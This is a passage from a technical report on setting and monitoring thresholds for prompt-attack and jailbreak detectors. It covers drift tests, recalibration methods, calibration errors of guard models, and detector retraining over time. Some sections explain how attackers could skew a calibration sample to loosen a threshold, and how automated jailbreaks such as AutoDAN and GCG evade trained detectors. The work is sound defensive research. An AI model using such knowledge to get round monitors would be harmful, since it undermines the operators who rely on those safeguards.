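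Garg and colleagues tested the method mainly on images. On new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its accuracy estimates were off by about one or two percentage points on average. On four other datasets, the estimates from one version of the method were off by 4 to 10 points when the images showed familiar subtypes of each class, and by 7 to 18 points when the subtypes were new. New attack types are probably closer to new subtypes.

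It has been proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift, because the same data can fit both covariate shift and label shift, and the classifier's error rate differs between the two.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide for prompt attacks. If one text in 1,000 is an attack, a fall in the TPR from 80% to 20% lowers accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, far less than the errors Garg and colleagues found. When a detector gives missed attacks scores near zero, as Biswas observed, its confidence that they are harmless is close to 1, so average thresholded confidence would count nearly all of them as correct decisions.

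### Confidence after a change in embeddings

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, examined whether a classifier's average confidence would reveal that it had failed after an update to its underlying language model. They embedded 10,000 online comments with two Qwen models and trained logistic regressions to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings. They then froze the classifiers and altered the test embeddings by adding random noise to every dimension, moving all embeddings in one fixed direction, or rotating them. After each alteration, they scaled the embeddings back to length one.

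AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 on the original embeddings. At a noise level of 0.028 it fell to about 0.50, no better than chance, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues report that 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8. They conclude that monitoring average confidence won't reliably reveal such failures.

But this operator would have noticed the change quickly by comparing average confidence with its earlier value. With two classes, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so its average over 100 texts has a standard error of at most 0.025. A fall of 0.12 is nearly five times as large, although its size wouldn't show that the classifier had become useless. Operators who only check whether confidence is still high are the most likely to miss the failure.

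It is also unclear how often real updates do this much damage. Sahoo and colleagues simulated the changes instead of comparing two versions of a model, and they list the size of real changes as an open question. They describe a noise level of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1°, which is right when the embeddings move in one fixed direction. But random noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 0.6 times the length of the embedding, which rotates it by about 31°.

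The result for movement in one direction is also puzzling, because adding the same vector to every embedding changes all the logits of a linear classifier by nearly the same amount. This should misplace the threshold and leave AUROC almost unchanged, but Sahoo and colleagues report that AUROC fell to about 0.5 for all three types of alteration. Their study is a good reason to retest a classifier after an update, though it is weak evidence that a typical update would ruin a prompt-attack detector.

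### Software updates and fixed test sets

A classifier's scores can change even when traffic doesn't, because of a new classifier version, a different tokenizer or a different length limit. If a detector reads the internal activity of the model it protects, a change to that model can also shift the scores, as Sheta and colleagues showed when they tested GradSafe.

Some providers warn customers that their thresholds may stop holding. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* covers a service that scores texts and images for harmful content such as violence or harassment. The service is not a prompt-attack detector, but customers can set their own thresholds on its scores in the same way. OpenAI plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and warns that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". The guide gives no schedule or procedure for checking these policies.

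OpenAI has also tried to make the scores more stable. Kivlichan wrote in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the new model's scores represent probabilities more accurately and will be more consistent across future versions. On OpenAI's forum, adharbertwork reported in *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive* that flags rose from about ten a day to about 1,000 when they tested the model with custom thresholds on a few thousand items a day, and that raising the thresholds didn't solve the problem. This is one unverified report, but an operator would notice a hundredfold increase from the alert rate alone.

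Operators can avoid unexpected model updates by choosing a fixed version. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI moderation guardrail* describes a wrapper that uses the latest moderation model by default but lets users select a dated version for reproducible results. A fixed version doesn't protect operators from changes in traffic, and they still have to test the next version before switching to it.

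The simplest test is to keep a fixed set of harmless prompts and attacks and rerun it after every software change. Because the texts are the same, any difference in scores must come from the software, and the operator can count the decisions that changed. Suppose the old version flagged 20 of 2,000 harmless prompts and the new one flags 45, with 30 prompts newly flagged and five newly allowed. If the versions were equally strict, the 35 changes should split about evenly, but the actual split is more than four standard errors from even. The test would be less sensitive with a separate sample for each version, because counts of 20 and 45 would then differ by only about three standard errors.

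A fixed set also helps explain a change in the alert rate. If the alert rate doubles but the results on the fixed set are the same, the traffic has changed. If the results on the fixed set have also changed, the software is at least partly responsible. The set should include long documents, several languages and texts that score near the threshold, where small changes in score alter decisions.

Testing a detector on a fixed set of attacks shows only whether it still catches those attacks. If a developer also uses the set to train the classifier or tune the threshold, the results will overstate how well the detector works.

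### Audits of flagged and allowed prompts

An operator can find both false alarms and new attacks by having people read a random sample of current traffic. Estimating the FPR takes fairly few labels. With 2,000 random harmless prompts, the operator should expect about 20 false alarms if the FPR is 1% and 40 if it is 2%. If they treat 30 or more as a warning, the chance of a false warning is about 2%, and the chance of missing a doubled FPR is about 4%.

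In live traffic with few attacks, nearly all of the allowed prompts are harmless, so the operator only has to read the flagged prompts among the 2,000 and remove the real attacks.

However, an operator can't find missed attacks by reading flagged prompts. Imagine two detectors that each screen 100,000 prompts with an FPR of 1%. One catches 80 of 100 attacks and the other catches 80 of 400. Both operators find 80 real attacks and about 1,000 false alarms, so they can't tell from the flagged prompts which detector they have.

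To find missed attacks, someone has to read allowed prompts, which takes far more work. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the TPR is 80%, about one allowed prompt in 5,000 is a missed attack. If the TPR falls to 20%, the share rises to about one in 1,250. The table shows roughly how many randomly sampled prompts an operator needs to label to answer different questions.

| Question | Labels needed |
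|---|---|
| Has the FPR doubled from 1% to 2%? | 2,000 harmless prompts |
| Have missed attacks risen from one in 5,000 allowed prompts to one in 1,250? | 10,000 allowed prompts |
| Are missed attacks rarer than one in 5,000, with 95% confidence? | 15,000 allowed prompts with no missed attack |
| How common are missed attacks, to within a factor of about two? | 50,000 allowed prompts, with about ten missed attacks |

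In the second row, the operator expects two missed attacks before the change and eight after it. A warning threshold of five missed attacks would give a false alarm about 5% of the time if nothing had changed, and no alarm about 10% of the time if the change had occurred. In the last row, ten missed attacks and 40 caught ones give an estimated TPR of 80%, but the true value could plausibly be between 68% and 89%. Reading 50,000 prompts at 30 seconds each would take more than 400 hours.

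Labelling errors add to the work. A reader who mistakes one harmless prompt in 1,000 for an attack would wrongly report about 50 missed attacks among 50,000 allowed prompts, compared with ten real ones, so someone has to check every reported miss again.

An operator can find missed attacks with fewer labels by reading more of the prompts that score just below the threshold. If half of all missed attacks are among the highest-scoring 5% of allowed prompts, reading 5,000 of those prompts would find about ten missed attacks, the same number as reading 50,000 allowed prompts chosen at random. To estimate the total, the operator must also sample the other 95% and weight each label by the inverse of the probability of selecting that prompt. This method saves no labels if missed attacks score as low as ordinary harmless prompts.

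### Sequential tests

The error rates in these examples apply to a single test. If nothing changes and the days are independent, an operator who repeats a test every day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that operators can check after every new label without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

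The operator first chooses a loss, such as 1 for each harmless prompt that the classifier flags and 0 for each one that it allows. The average loss is then the FPR. From labelled source data, they calculate an upper limit U for the original FPR. As labels arrive from current traffic, they update a lower limit L for the current FPR, which is valid at all times at once. The test raises an alarm when

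L > U + tolerance.

The tolerance is the increase the operator is willing to ignore. If the true increase stays within it, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most a level chosen in advance, such as 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points in the error rate. Of the image distortions they applied, only moving the digits within the frame consistently caused an alarm, while others left the classifier accurate enough. Unlike the distribution tests, this test can therefore avoid raising alarms for harmless shifts.

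The source limit can be loose if the operator uses a general formula. With 1,000 harmless source texts, a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, adds about 4.3 percentage points to the measured FPR (at 97.5% confidence), far too much for a budget of 1%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that are tighter when losses vary little. They also allow the alarm to use a fixed limit, such as an FPR of 2%, which requires no source estimate.

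Some of their tightest bounds come from the mathematics of betting. In a simple version, an operator starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the FPR is at most 1%. Each harmless prompt the classifier flags doubles the stake, and each one it allows multiplies the stake by 0.98/0.99. At an FPR of 1% the bet is fair, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the operator continues. If the FPR is 2% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 800 harmless prompts on average.

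If the FPR doubles only after a long quiet period, the stake has shrunk to almost nothing by then and takes a long time to recover. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution in which the operator starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. The guarantee then applies to the average time until a false alarm. For that average to be at least 100,000 harmless prompts, a stake has to reach 100,000 before the alarm is raised, which takes about 3,000 harmless prompts after the FPR doubles and about 500 if it rises to 5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes the same pattern for its own method, where the expected delay is shorter when the risk increases more.

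The same bet works for missed attacks if people label a random sample of allowed prompts. Detecting a rise in the share of missed attacks among these prompts from one in 5,000 to one in 1,250 would take about 7,000 labels on average, with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This share also rises when attacks become more common at the same TPR, so an alarm doesn't prove that the detector has become worse. An alarm also doesn't show whether a new threshold would help.

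Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, try to reduce the number of human labels by adding labels from another model, such as a language model acting as a judge. In its simplest form, their estimate is

estimated loss = average loss on unlabelled texts, using the judge's labels + average correction on human-labelled texts,

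where the correction is the loss according to the human label minus the loss according to the judge's label. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the judge is bad.

The number of labels this saves depends on the judge. If the judge misses the same new attacks as the detector, only the human labels can reveal them. When one in 5,000 allowed prompts is a missed attack, a random sample of 1,000 human-labelled allowed prompts has an 82% chance of containing no missed attacks.

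## What does recalibrating on deployment data repair, and what can it break?

An operator who finds that a threshold no longer works can recalibrate by choosing a new threshold on new data or by remapping the scores. Neither step changes the classifier, and any increasing remapping keeps the texts in the same order. Recalibration therefore can't repair a ranking failure and can only select another of the operating points the classifier already has on the new traffic.

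Remapping the scores doesn't change the operating point if the operator remaps the threshold too. For an increasing function g, a score s is at least t exactly when g(s) is at least g(t), so the system flags the same texts. Remapping can change the operating point when the operator compares the new scores with a fixed threshold, such as 0.5 or the one from the cost rule.

| Method | New data needed | Main assumption |
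|---|---|---|
| Quantile reset | A sample of harmless target texts | Later harmless texts come from the same distribution |
| Prior correction | The new prevalence | Texts within each class haven't changed, and source scores are accurate probabilities |
| Temperature or Platt scaling | Labelled attacks and harmless texts | Scores and labels keep the same relation in later traffic |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Many unlabelled target texts | Only the mix of texts has changed |
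| Adaptive conformal inference | A continuing supply of labels | Labels arrive soon after the decisions |

### Choosing the quantile again

The simplest repair, which requires no attack examples, is to score a sample of current harmless texts and apply the quantile rule to the scores. This brings false alarms back to the budgeted rate, but Tehabsim and colleagues found that it can greatly reduce detection on real chat.

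Used plainly, the rule exceeds the budget about half the time. The Neyman-Pearson procedure of Tong and colleagues limits that risk. The operator sorts n harmless scores from lowest to highest and flags any text that scores above the k-th. The chance that the true FPR exceeds the budget *a* is then at most

v(k) = sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − a)^j × a^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j texts from n. This is the probability that at most n − k of the sampled texts belong to the highest-scoring fraction *a* of all harmless texts. The operator picks a tolerance, such as 5%, and takes the smallest k for which v(k) is within it. For continuous scores the formula is exact.

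The table applies the procedure to a budget of 1% and a tolerance of 5%. The last column uses the normal-distribution example, in which an FPR of exactly 1% gives a TPR of 75%.

| Harmless texts | Threshold | Expected FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% | 66% |
| 2,000 | 13th highest | 0.65% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 73% |

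The safety margin lowers detection by about nine points with 1,000 harmless texts and by two points with 10,000. An operator can therefore catch more attacks by collecting more harmless texts.

Tong and colleagues designed the procedure for developers who are still training a classifier. The developers use half of the texts in the protected class for training and the other half to set the threshold. They can repeat this with several random splits and have the resulting classifiers vote, which lowered the average miss rate in Tong and colleagues' experiments. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) applies this voting version to text classification, with nine splits for each of five kinds of classifier. An operator who buys a finished detector has nothing to train and can use every harmless text to set the threshold.

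If a few customers supply most of the sample, the texts aren't independent, and the risk of exceeding the budget is higher than v(k).

### Correcting for prevalence

A classifier trained on data with many attacks overstates the chance of an attack in traffic where attacks are rare. If the texts within each class have stayed the same, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)],

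where the odds are p / (1 − p) and π is the prevalence. In Fomin's collection, 47% of texts are attacks. For a calibrated classifier trained at that prevalence and used where one text in 1,000 is an attack, the correction divides the odds by about 886.

| Score on the training scale | Chance of an attack at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 53% |

A text therefore needs a score of about 0.999 before it is more likely than not to be an attack. The right threshold may be lower, because it also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed attack is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cost rule is to flag any text with at least a 1% chance of being an attack, which corresponds to a score of 0.90 on the training scale.

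The old prevalence in the formula is the one the classifier effectively learned, so a developer who gives both classes equal total weight, as Fomin did, should enter 50% regardless of the proportion of attacks in the collection.

The correction is especially simple for LLaDA-Guard, a model that Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Safety Reconstructed* to detect harmful prompts and responses. Its score is the estimated log-probability of a text given the label "unsafe" minus its estimated log-probability given the label "safe". With equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, a score above 0 means that the text is more likely unsafe than safe. For this to hold when only 0.1% of texts are unsafe, the score would have to exceed log(999), or about 6.9. Lek and colleagues use a threshold of 0 and point out that operators often don't know the prevalence, which they would need to choose a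 better threshold.

Prior correction also depends heavily on the accuracy of extreme scores. Suppose that only 99% of the source texts with a score of 0.999 are attacks. A text with that score in the new traffic then has a 10% chance of being an attack, rather than the 53% that prior correction would give. A developer needs several hundred source texts with scores in that range to tell 99% from 99.9%.

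An operator who sets the threshold to meet a false-positive budget can skip the correction. The correction shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount, so shifting the threshold by that amount leaves the false-positive and true-positive rates unchanged.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

Prior correction assumes that the source probabilities are accurate. If they aren't, an operator with labelled attacks and harmless texts can fit a curve that makes them more accurate. Let m be the attack logit minus the harmless logit, and let σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) be the function that turns it into a probability. Then

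temperature scaling: p = σ(m / T),
Platt scaling: p = σ(A × m + B).

The operator chooses T, or A and B, to maximize the likelihood of the labelled data. A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5. It never moves a text across 0.5, because m = 0 gives 0.5 at every temperature, but it changes decisions at other fixed thresholds. With T = 2, a cost threshold of 0.01 flags texts whose m is at least −9.2, compared with −4.6 before scaling.

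Platt scaling can also move the point where p equals 0.5. Prior correction is the special case with A = 1 and B equal to the change in log-odds. For the same reason, a Platt curve reflects the prevalence of attacks in the data used to fit it. An operator who fits one on equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts still has to correct it for the prevalence in live traffic. The lack of this correction may explain the poor result on Luo and colleagues' English control.

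*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much such methods help. The study examined nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. These models mainly detect harmful content rather than injections. Six of them classify prompts, and the table shows the expected calibration error of each, in percent, averaged over seven prompt datasets.

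| Guard model | Unchanged | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

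Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest and applied it to every dataset, which barely helped. They then fitted it for three Llama Guard models on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data and tested it on that dataset's test prompts. The first Llama Guard's error fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the XSTest temperature. For this model, the small WildGuardMix sample reduced the error more than the larger XSTest set did, though most of the error remained.

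The other two methods need no labels. Contextual calibration gives the model an empty input, such as a single space, and divides the probabilities it later outputs by the ones it output for that input. It helped five of the six models and made WildGuard much worse.

Batch calibration divides each class probability by its average over a batch of new texts and then rescales the results. This raised the average error for all six models. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in the proportions of safe and unsafe texts are the cause, and their detailed results support this. Two of the seven datasets contain only unsafe prompts, so the method removes the high average probability of the unsafe class as if it were a bias. On the other five datasets, the average error fell slightly for two models and rose by less than four points for the other four.

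Batch calibration would do far more damage in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. Suppose the classifier's average attack probability is 1%. Batch calibration then multiplies the odds of every text by 99, which raises a text at 1% to 50%. At a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag every text that originally scored above 1%.

### Calibration errors of current guard models

Newer guard models still have sizeable calibration errors. Lek and colleagues compared 13 of them on seven datasets of prompts and responses. Average calibration error was 8.8% for their own LLaDA-Guard, 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard, 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 25.8% for the smaller of two Granite Guardian models. LLaDA-Guard's lead is small, and independent researchers have not yet confirmed it.

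Both studies tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on ToxicChat. Llama Guard 3's error was 14.5% in the earlier study and 7.7% in the later one, and WildGuard's was 19.8% and 8.0%. The models are the same, so these differences must come from how the researchers formatted the prompts, selected the data or calculated the error, and they don't show that guard models have improved since 2024. The differences are larger than the gap between most of the leading models.

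The comparison also includes a clear case where a new threshold would help. On a set of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, the smallest ShieldGemma model ranks well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 90.9%, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is only 26.2%. That threshold is far too high for this data. About half of the responses are unsafe, so even a threshold low enough to flag every response would raise F1 to about 67%.

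### Weighting old texts to resemble new traffic

An operator who has plenty of unlabelled traffic but few new labels can use a version of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out scores to set thresholds with guaranteed error rates. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each old example a weight that reflects how common it is in the new data.

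To control false alarms, let w(x) be the number of times as common a harmless text x is in the target as in the source. For a new text x, source text i receives the weight

w(x_i) / [w(x_1) + ... + w(x_n) + w(x)].

The new text receives the remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, and the method treats its score as infinite. The threshold is the (1 − a) quantile of the weighted scores, and the operator flags texts that score above it.

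Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmless validation texts are chat messages and 100 are documents, but half of current harmless traffic is documents. To match that mix, each chat message gets a weight of 0.56 and each document a weight of 5. Assume scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for chat messages and 0.7 for documents. The old threshold of 2.47, which gave an FPR of 1% on the validation mix, now gives 2.3%. With ample data, weighting raises the threshold to about 2.81 and returns the FPR to 1%.

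The heavily weighted documents dominate the result, so the sample is worth less than its size. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common approximation for the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which gives 360 here instead of 1,000.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests the weighted method on measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a target error rate of 10%. After the data were shifted, the error rate was 17.8% without weighting and 9.2% with it. Weighting also made the results vary more between trials, as the smaller effective sample would suggest. The test used the true weights, which an operator would have to estimate.

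The estimate may be poor for text. A common method converts the probabilities of an old-versus-new classifier into weights. If harmless texts differ as sharply as the old and new attacks in Biswas's test, nearly every old text gets a weight close to zero, and the effective sample shrinks to a few texts. If the source data contain no tool outputs, weighting cannot estimate how they would score. Unlabelled traffic also contains attacks, which can distort the weights.

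The formula also prevents the system from flagging some unusual texts. If the w values of 1,000 source texts sum to 1,000 and the budget is 1%, any new text with a w above about 10 carries more than 1% of the total weight. The threshold for that text is then infinite, so the system never flags it. The operator should send such texts to another check instead of letting them through.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the corresponding weights for label shift. A threshold set using only harmless texts doesn't need them, because label shift doesn't change the distribution of harmless texts.

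### Adjusting the threshold after every label

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference for data that keep changing. The operator replaces the fixed budget with a working budget and updates it after each labelled harmless text:

a_(t+1) = a_t + γ × (a − e_t).

Here e_t is 1 if the system flagged the text and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of each step. The next threshold is the (1 − a_t) quantile of the harmless scores. With a budget of 1% and a γ of 0.005, a false alarm lowers the working budget by about half a percentage point, and 99 correct decisions on harmless texts restore it.

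The method makes no assumption about how the data change. If the working budget starts at *a*, the average FPR after N labelled harmless texts differs from the budget by at most (1 − a + γ) / (γ × N). In the example, the operator needs about 40,000 labels to guarantee an average within half a percentage point of 1%. When attacks are rare, the operator can get most of these labels with little effort by reviewing the flagged texts and assuming the allowed ones are harmless.

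The guarantee covers only the average, so the threshold can be badly wrong for a while. Three false alarms in quick succession push the working budget below zero, and the system then flags nothing, including attacks, until nearly 100 harmless texts have passed. A smaller γ makes this less likely but slows the response to real changes. An operator can also set a maximum threshold, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

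### Attacks in the calibration sample

All of these methods can go wrong if the data are not what the operator thinks they are. A sample of live traffic usually contains some attacks. If a share c of a supposedly harmless sample consists of attacks, a threshold that flags a fraction *a* of the sample has a real FPR of

(a − c × TPR) / (1 − c).

If 0.5% of the sample is attacks and all of them score above the threshold, a nominal FPR of 1% is actually about 0.5%, as with the labelling errors in ToxicChat. In the normal-distribution example, some attacks score below the threshold, so the error is slightly smaller at first.

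| Attacks in the sample | Threshold | Real FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 2.48 | 0.7% | 70% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.4% | 63% |
| 2% | 3.11 | 0.1% | 45% |

In every row, the operator would see exactly 1% of the sampled texts flagged. A wave of attacks just before a scheduled reset could therefore weaken the detector when it is most needed.

Only the highest scores determine the threshold, so a reviewer doesn't need to check the whole sample for attacks. With 1,000 texts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the reviewer can read the 50 highest-scoring texts, remove the attacks and choose the threshold from the texts that remain. Attacks with low scores stay in the sample but hardly affect the threshold.

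### Labels from one side of the threshold

Many operators only have labels for flagged prompts, because those are the ones that staff review or users complain about. These labels show how many false alarms and caught attacks a higher threshold would remove, but not how many a lower threshold would add. An operator who relies on them can therefore find evidence for raising the threshold but never for lowering it. A Platt curve fitted to these labels also extrapolates for all scores below the threshold.

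One shortcut is to treat every allowed prompt as harmless and recalibrate on those prompts. This sample excludes the highest-scoring harmless prompts, which the classifier already blocked, so a threshold that flags the top 1% of the sample is too low. If the old false-positive rate (FPR) was 1%, the new threshold flags that 1% again and another 1% of the rest, for an FPR of 1.99%. After ten such resets the FPR is 10.5%, even if the traffic never changes and each reset appears to meet the 1% budget.

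The safeguard against both problems is to draw the sample at random from all traffic, flagged and allowed alike.

### Small samples and repeated resets

Recalibrating can also replace a working threshold with a worse one, because a threshold set on only 200 harmless texts may give a false-positive rate far from the target.

Testing the old threshold before resetting it is safer. At an FPR of 1%, it should flag about two of the 200 texts, and the chance that it flags at least six is below 2%. If the operator resets only when it flags at least six, most resets will follow a real change. This rule would still catch an increase to 5.2%, as in the example with new customers, about 95% of the time. When a reset is necessary, the operator can use the Neyman-Pearson procedure to check whether the sample is large enough.

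Repeating a check until it passes can approve a threshold whose false positive rate (FPR) is too high. Suppose a threshold has a true FPR of 2%, and the operator tests it on 200 new harmless texts each week until a sample shows 1% or less. Each check has about a 24% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of five passes is 74%. The operator should fix the number of attempts in advance and keep a final test sample that isn't used to choose the threshold.

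If resets are planned, the operator can divide the tolerated chance of exceeding the budget among them. Limiting the chance that any of 52 weekly thresholds exceeds the budget to 5% leaves each threshold a chance of about 0.1%. This raises the minimum sample for a 1% budget from 299 harmless texts to 692 each week. At that minimum, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, so an operator who wants good detection would need more data or fewer resets.

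### Calibration traffic that opponents can influence

Anyone who can send text to a system can get text into its calibration sample. An attacker may try to push the threshold too high, so that attacks pass, or too low, so that false alarms lead the operator to switch the detector off. Statistical guarantees that assume independent texts from one distribution don't cover such manipulation.

The harm depends on how much of the sample one party controls. If that share is q and it is smaller than the budget *a*, the FPR among everyone else's texts in the sample stays between

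(a − q) / (1 − q) and a / (1 − q).

If the false-positive budget is 1% and each account can supply at most 0.1% of the sample, a single account can lower the false-positive rate only to about 0.9% or raise it barely above 1%. Once the share of the sample that an attacker controls (q) reaches the budget, the attacker can raise the threshold without limit, so strict budgets are easier to disturb than loose ones.

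A per-account cap doesn't stop accounts that work together. Operators can also draw part of the sample from users they have reason to trust, and require a person to approve any large change in the threshold. Before deploying a new threshold, they can test it on a fixed set of known attacks. If detection drops sharply, they should keep the old threshold until they find out why.

### When the detector needs retraining

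Recalibration can't help when new attacks score like harmless texts. The operator then has to retrain the classifier, which can change how it ranks texts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how much retraining helped from February to December 2023.

Piet and colleagues' benchmark has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat, all arranged by date. They simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing ten templates a day from a set of 76 and combining each with a harmful request. The templates came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on them. Half the draws favoured templates with many votes, and the other half favoured those gaining votes quickly.

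The detector is a fine-tuned Llama model with three billion parameters. One version was trained only on the first month's data. Another was retrained each week on all the data so far, using its own labels for the new prompts. A third was retrained the same way, but with the correct labels.

| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
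| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the miss rate of the frozen detector rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Piet and colleagues compared the detectors at matched FPRs, so only the classifier was frozen, and its threshold was already set to give an FPR of 0.1%. Resetting the threshold therefore could not recover the missed attacks without raising the FPR, while retraining recovered nearly all of them. These figures don't show how far the FPR would have drifted at a threshold set in the first month.

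Retraining on a detector's own labels worked because most attacks changed slowly. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks came from 76 templates, so each template appears about 40 times on average, and many later attacks had near-copies in earlier weeks. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it.

The method was less reliable when the first detector had less labelled data. With only one week of labels, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels gave a TPR of 97.5% at a 1% FPR, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained. Retraining every two months lowered the TPR to 96.3%. Weekly retraining on only the half of the data with the most uncertain scores also removed the benefit, even when the first detector had a full month of labels.

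Self-labelling would be riskier in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rarer than in the benchmark. About one benchmark prompt in six is a jailbreak, so if the detector labels prompts with a TPR of 99.7% and an FPR of 0.1%, only about 0.5% of the prompts it labels as attacks are harmless. At the same rates, if only one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, about half of the prompts labelled as attacks are harmless. The detector would then be retrained on its own false positives, and the next version might flag more prompts like them. An operator can prevent this by having people check the prompts labelled as attacks before each retraining, which is manageable when there are few of them.

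Checking those prompts does not catch attacks that the detector labels as harmless. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two automated attack methods that were not in the benchmark, AutoDAN and GCG. Of the prompts that produced a harmful response, it caught 10% for AutoDAN and 14% for GCG.

For such cases they built a second system, called active monitoring, which examines how a model responds to a prompt. It starts with prompts that led to a harmful response. A language model separates the harmful request from the surrounding text, and the system replaces that request with ten other harmful ones. If the responses cover at least five different types of harm, the system treats the surrounding text as a jailbreak.

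At a 1% FPR, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the benchmark's jailbreaks that produced harmful responses, and 81.5% of all attempts. This was worse than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks, but active monitoring did much better on unfamiliar ones, catching 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. Because active monitoring needs the model's response first, Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag new attacks for analysts, who can add them to the detector's training data.

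## Which threshold should a published result use?

A researcher who publishes error rates has to choose one threshold, or a few, and the choice determines what the rates mean. Error rates at a frozen threshold describe the system as shipped. Rates at a reset threshold show what an operator could achieve with a given number of labelled target texts. Rates at an oracle threshold give an upper bound on the performance that any choice of threshold could achieve on that test set.

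An oracle result, for which the threshold is chosen using the test labels, is most informative when it is bad. *PIDS-Bench* tried every threshold on its three trained detectors and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of 872 harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. The lowest FPR at that F1 was 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, averaged over five training runs, and 24.1% for the word-frequency detector. Choosing the threshold more carefully therefore could not have met both targets on these data. A good oracle result shows only that a good threshold exists, and an operator would still have to find it without the labels.

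### Threshold leakage

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) lists ten pitfalls, including biased parameter selection, in which a system's settings depend on the test set. This is a form of leakage, because information from the test data gets into the system under test. Choosing a threshold on test labels is an example if the researcher presents the result as deployment performance.

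A paper can honestly report results at an oracle threshold if it labels them that way. Liu, for example, says that his oracle thresholds favour the detectors and that a real deployment would have to choose a threshold in advance.

Leakage from choosing a threshold on the test set can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold to flag 1% of the 200 harmless texts in a test set. The reported FPR is then 1% by construction, whatever the true FPR is. This method ignores the attacks, so it doesn't fit the threshold to them, but a threshold chosen for the best F1 on the test set fits chance features of both classes.

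A larger test set reduces this error but not the other one, which arises because the oracle threshold is chosen with knowledge of the target distribution. Even with unlimited data, an oracle result describes a detector whose threshold fits that distribution, and the threshold of the detector that customers receive may not.

### The case for a fixed threshold

Fixing the threshold before seeing the results removes a choice that readers can't check. Otherwise, a researcher can try several rules for setting it and several samples of harmless text, then report only the combination that worked.

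Freezing the threshold also keeps failures visible. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas froze each threshold to find out how an operating point reasonably chosen on a clean benchmark behaves when the attacks change. His results show ProtectAI-v2's FPR of 39.7% on BIPIA documents only because he left the threshold alone, since resetting it would have changed the reported figure to 1%.

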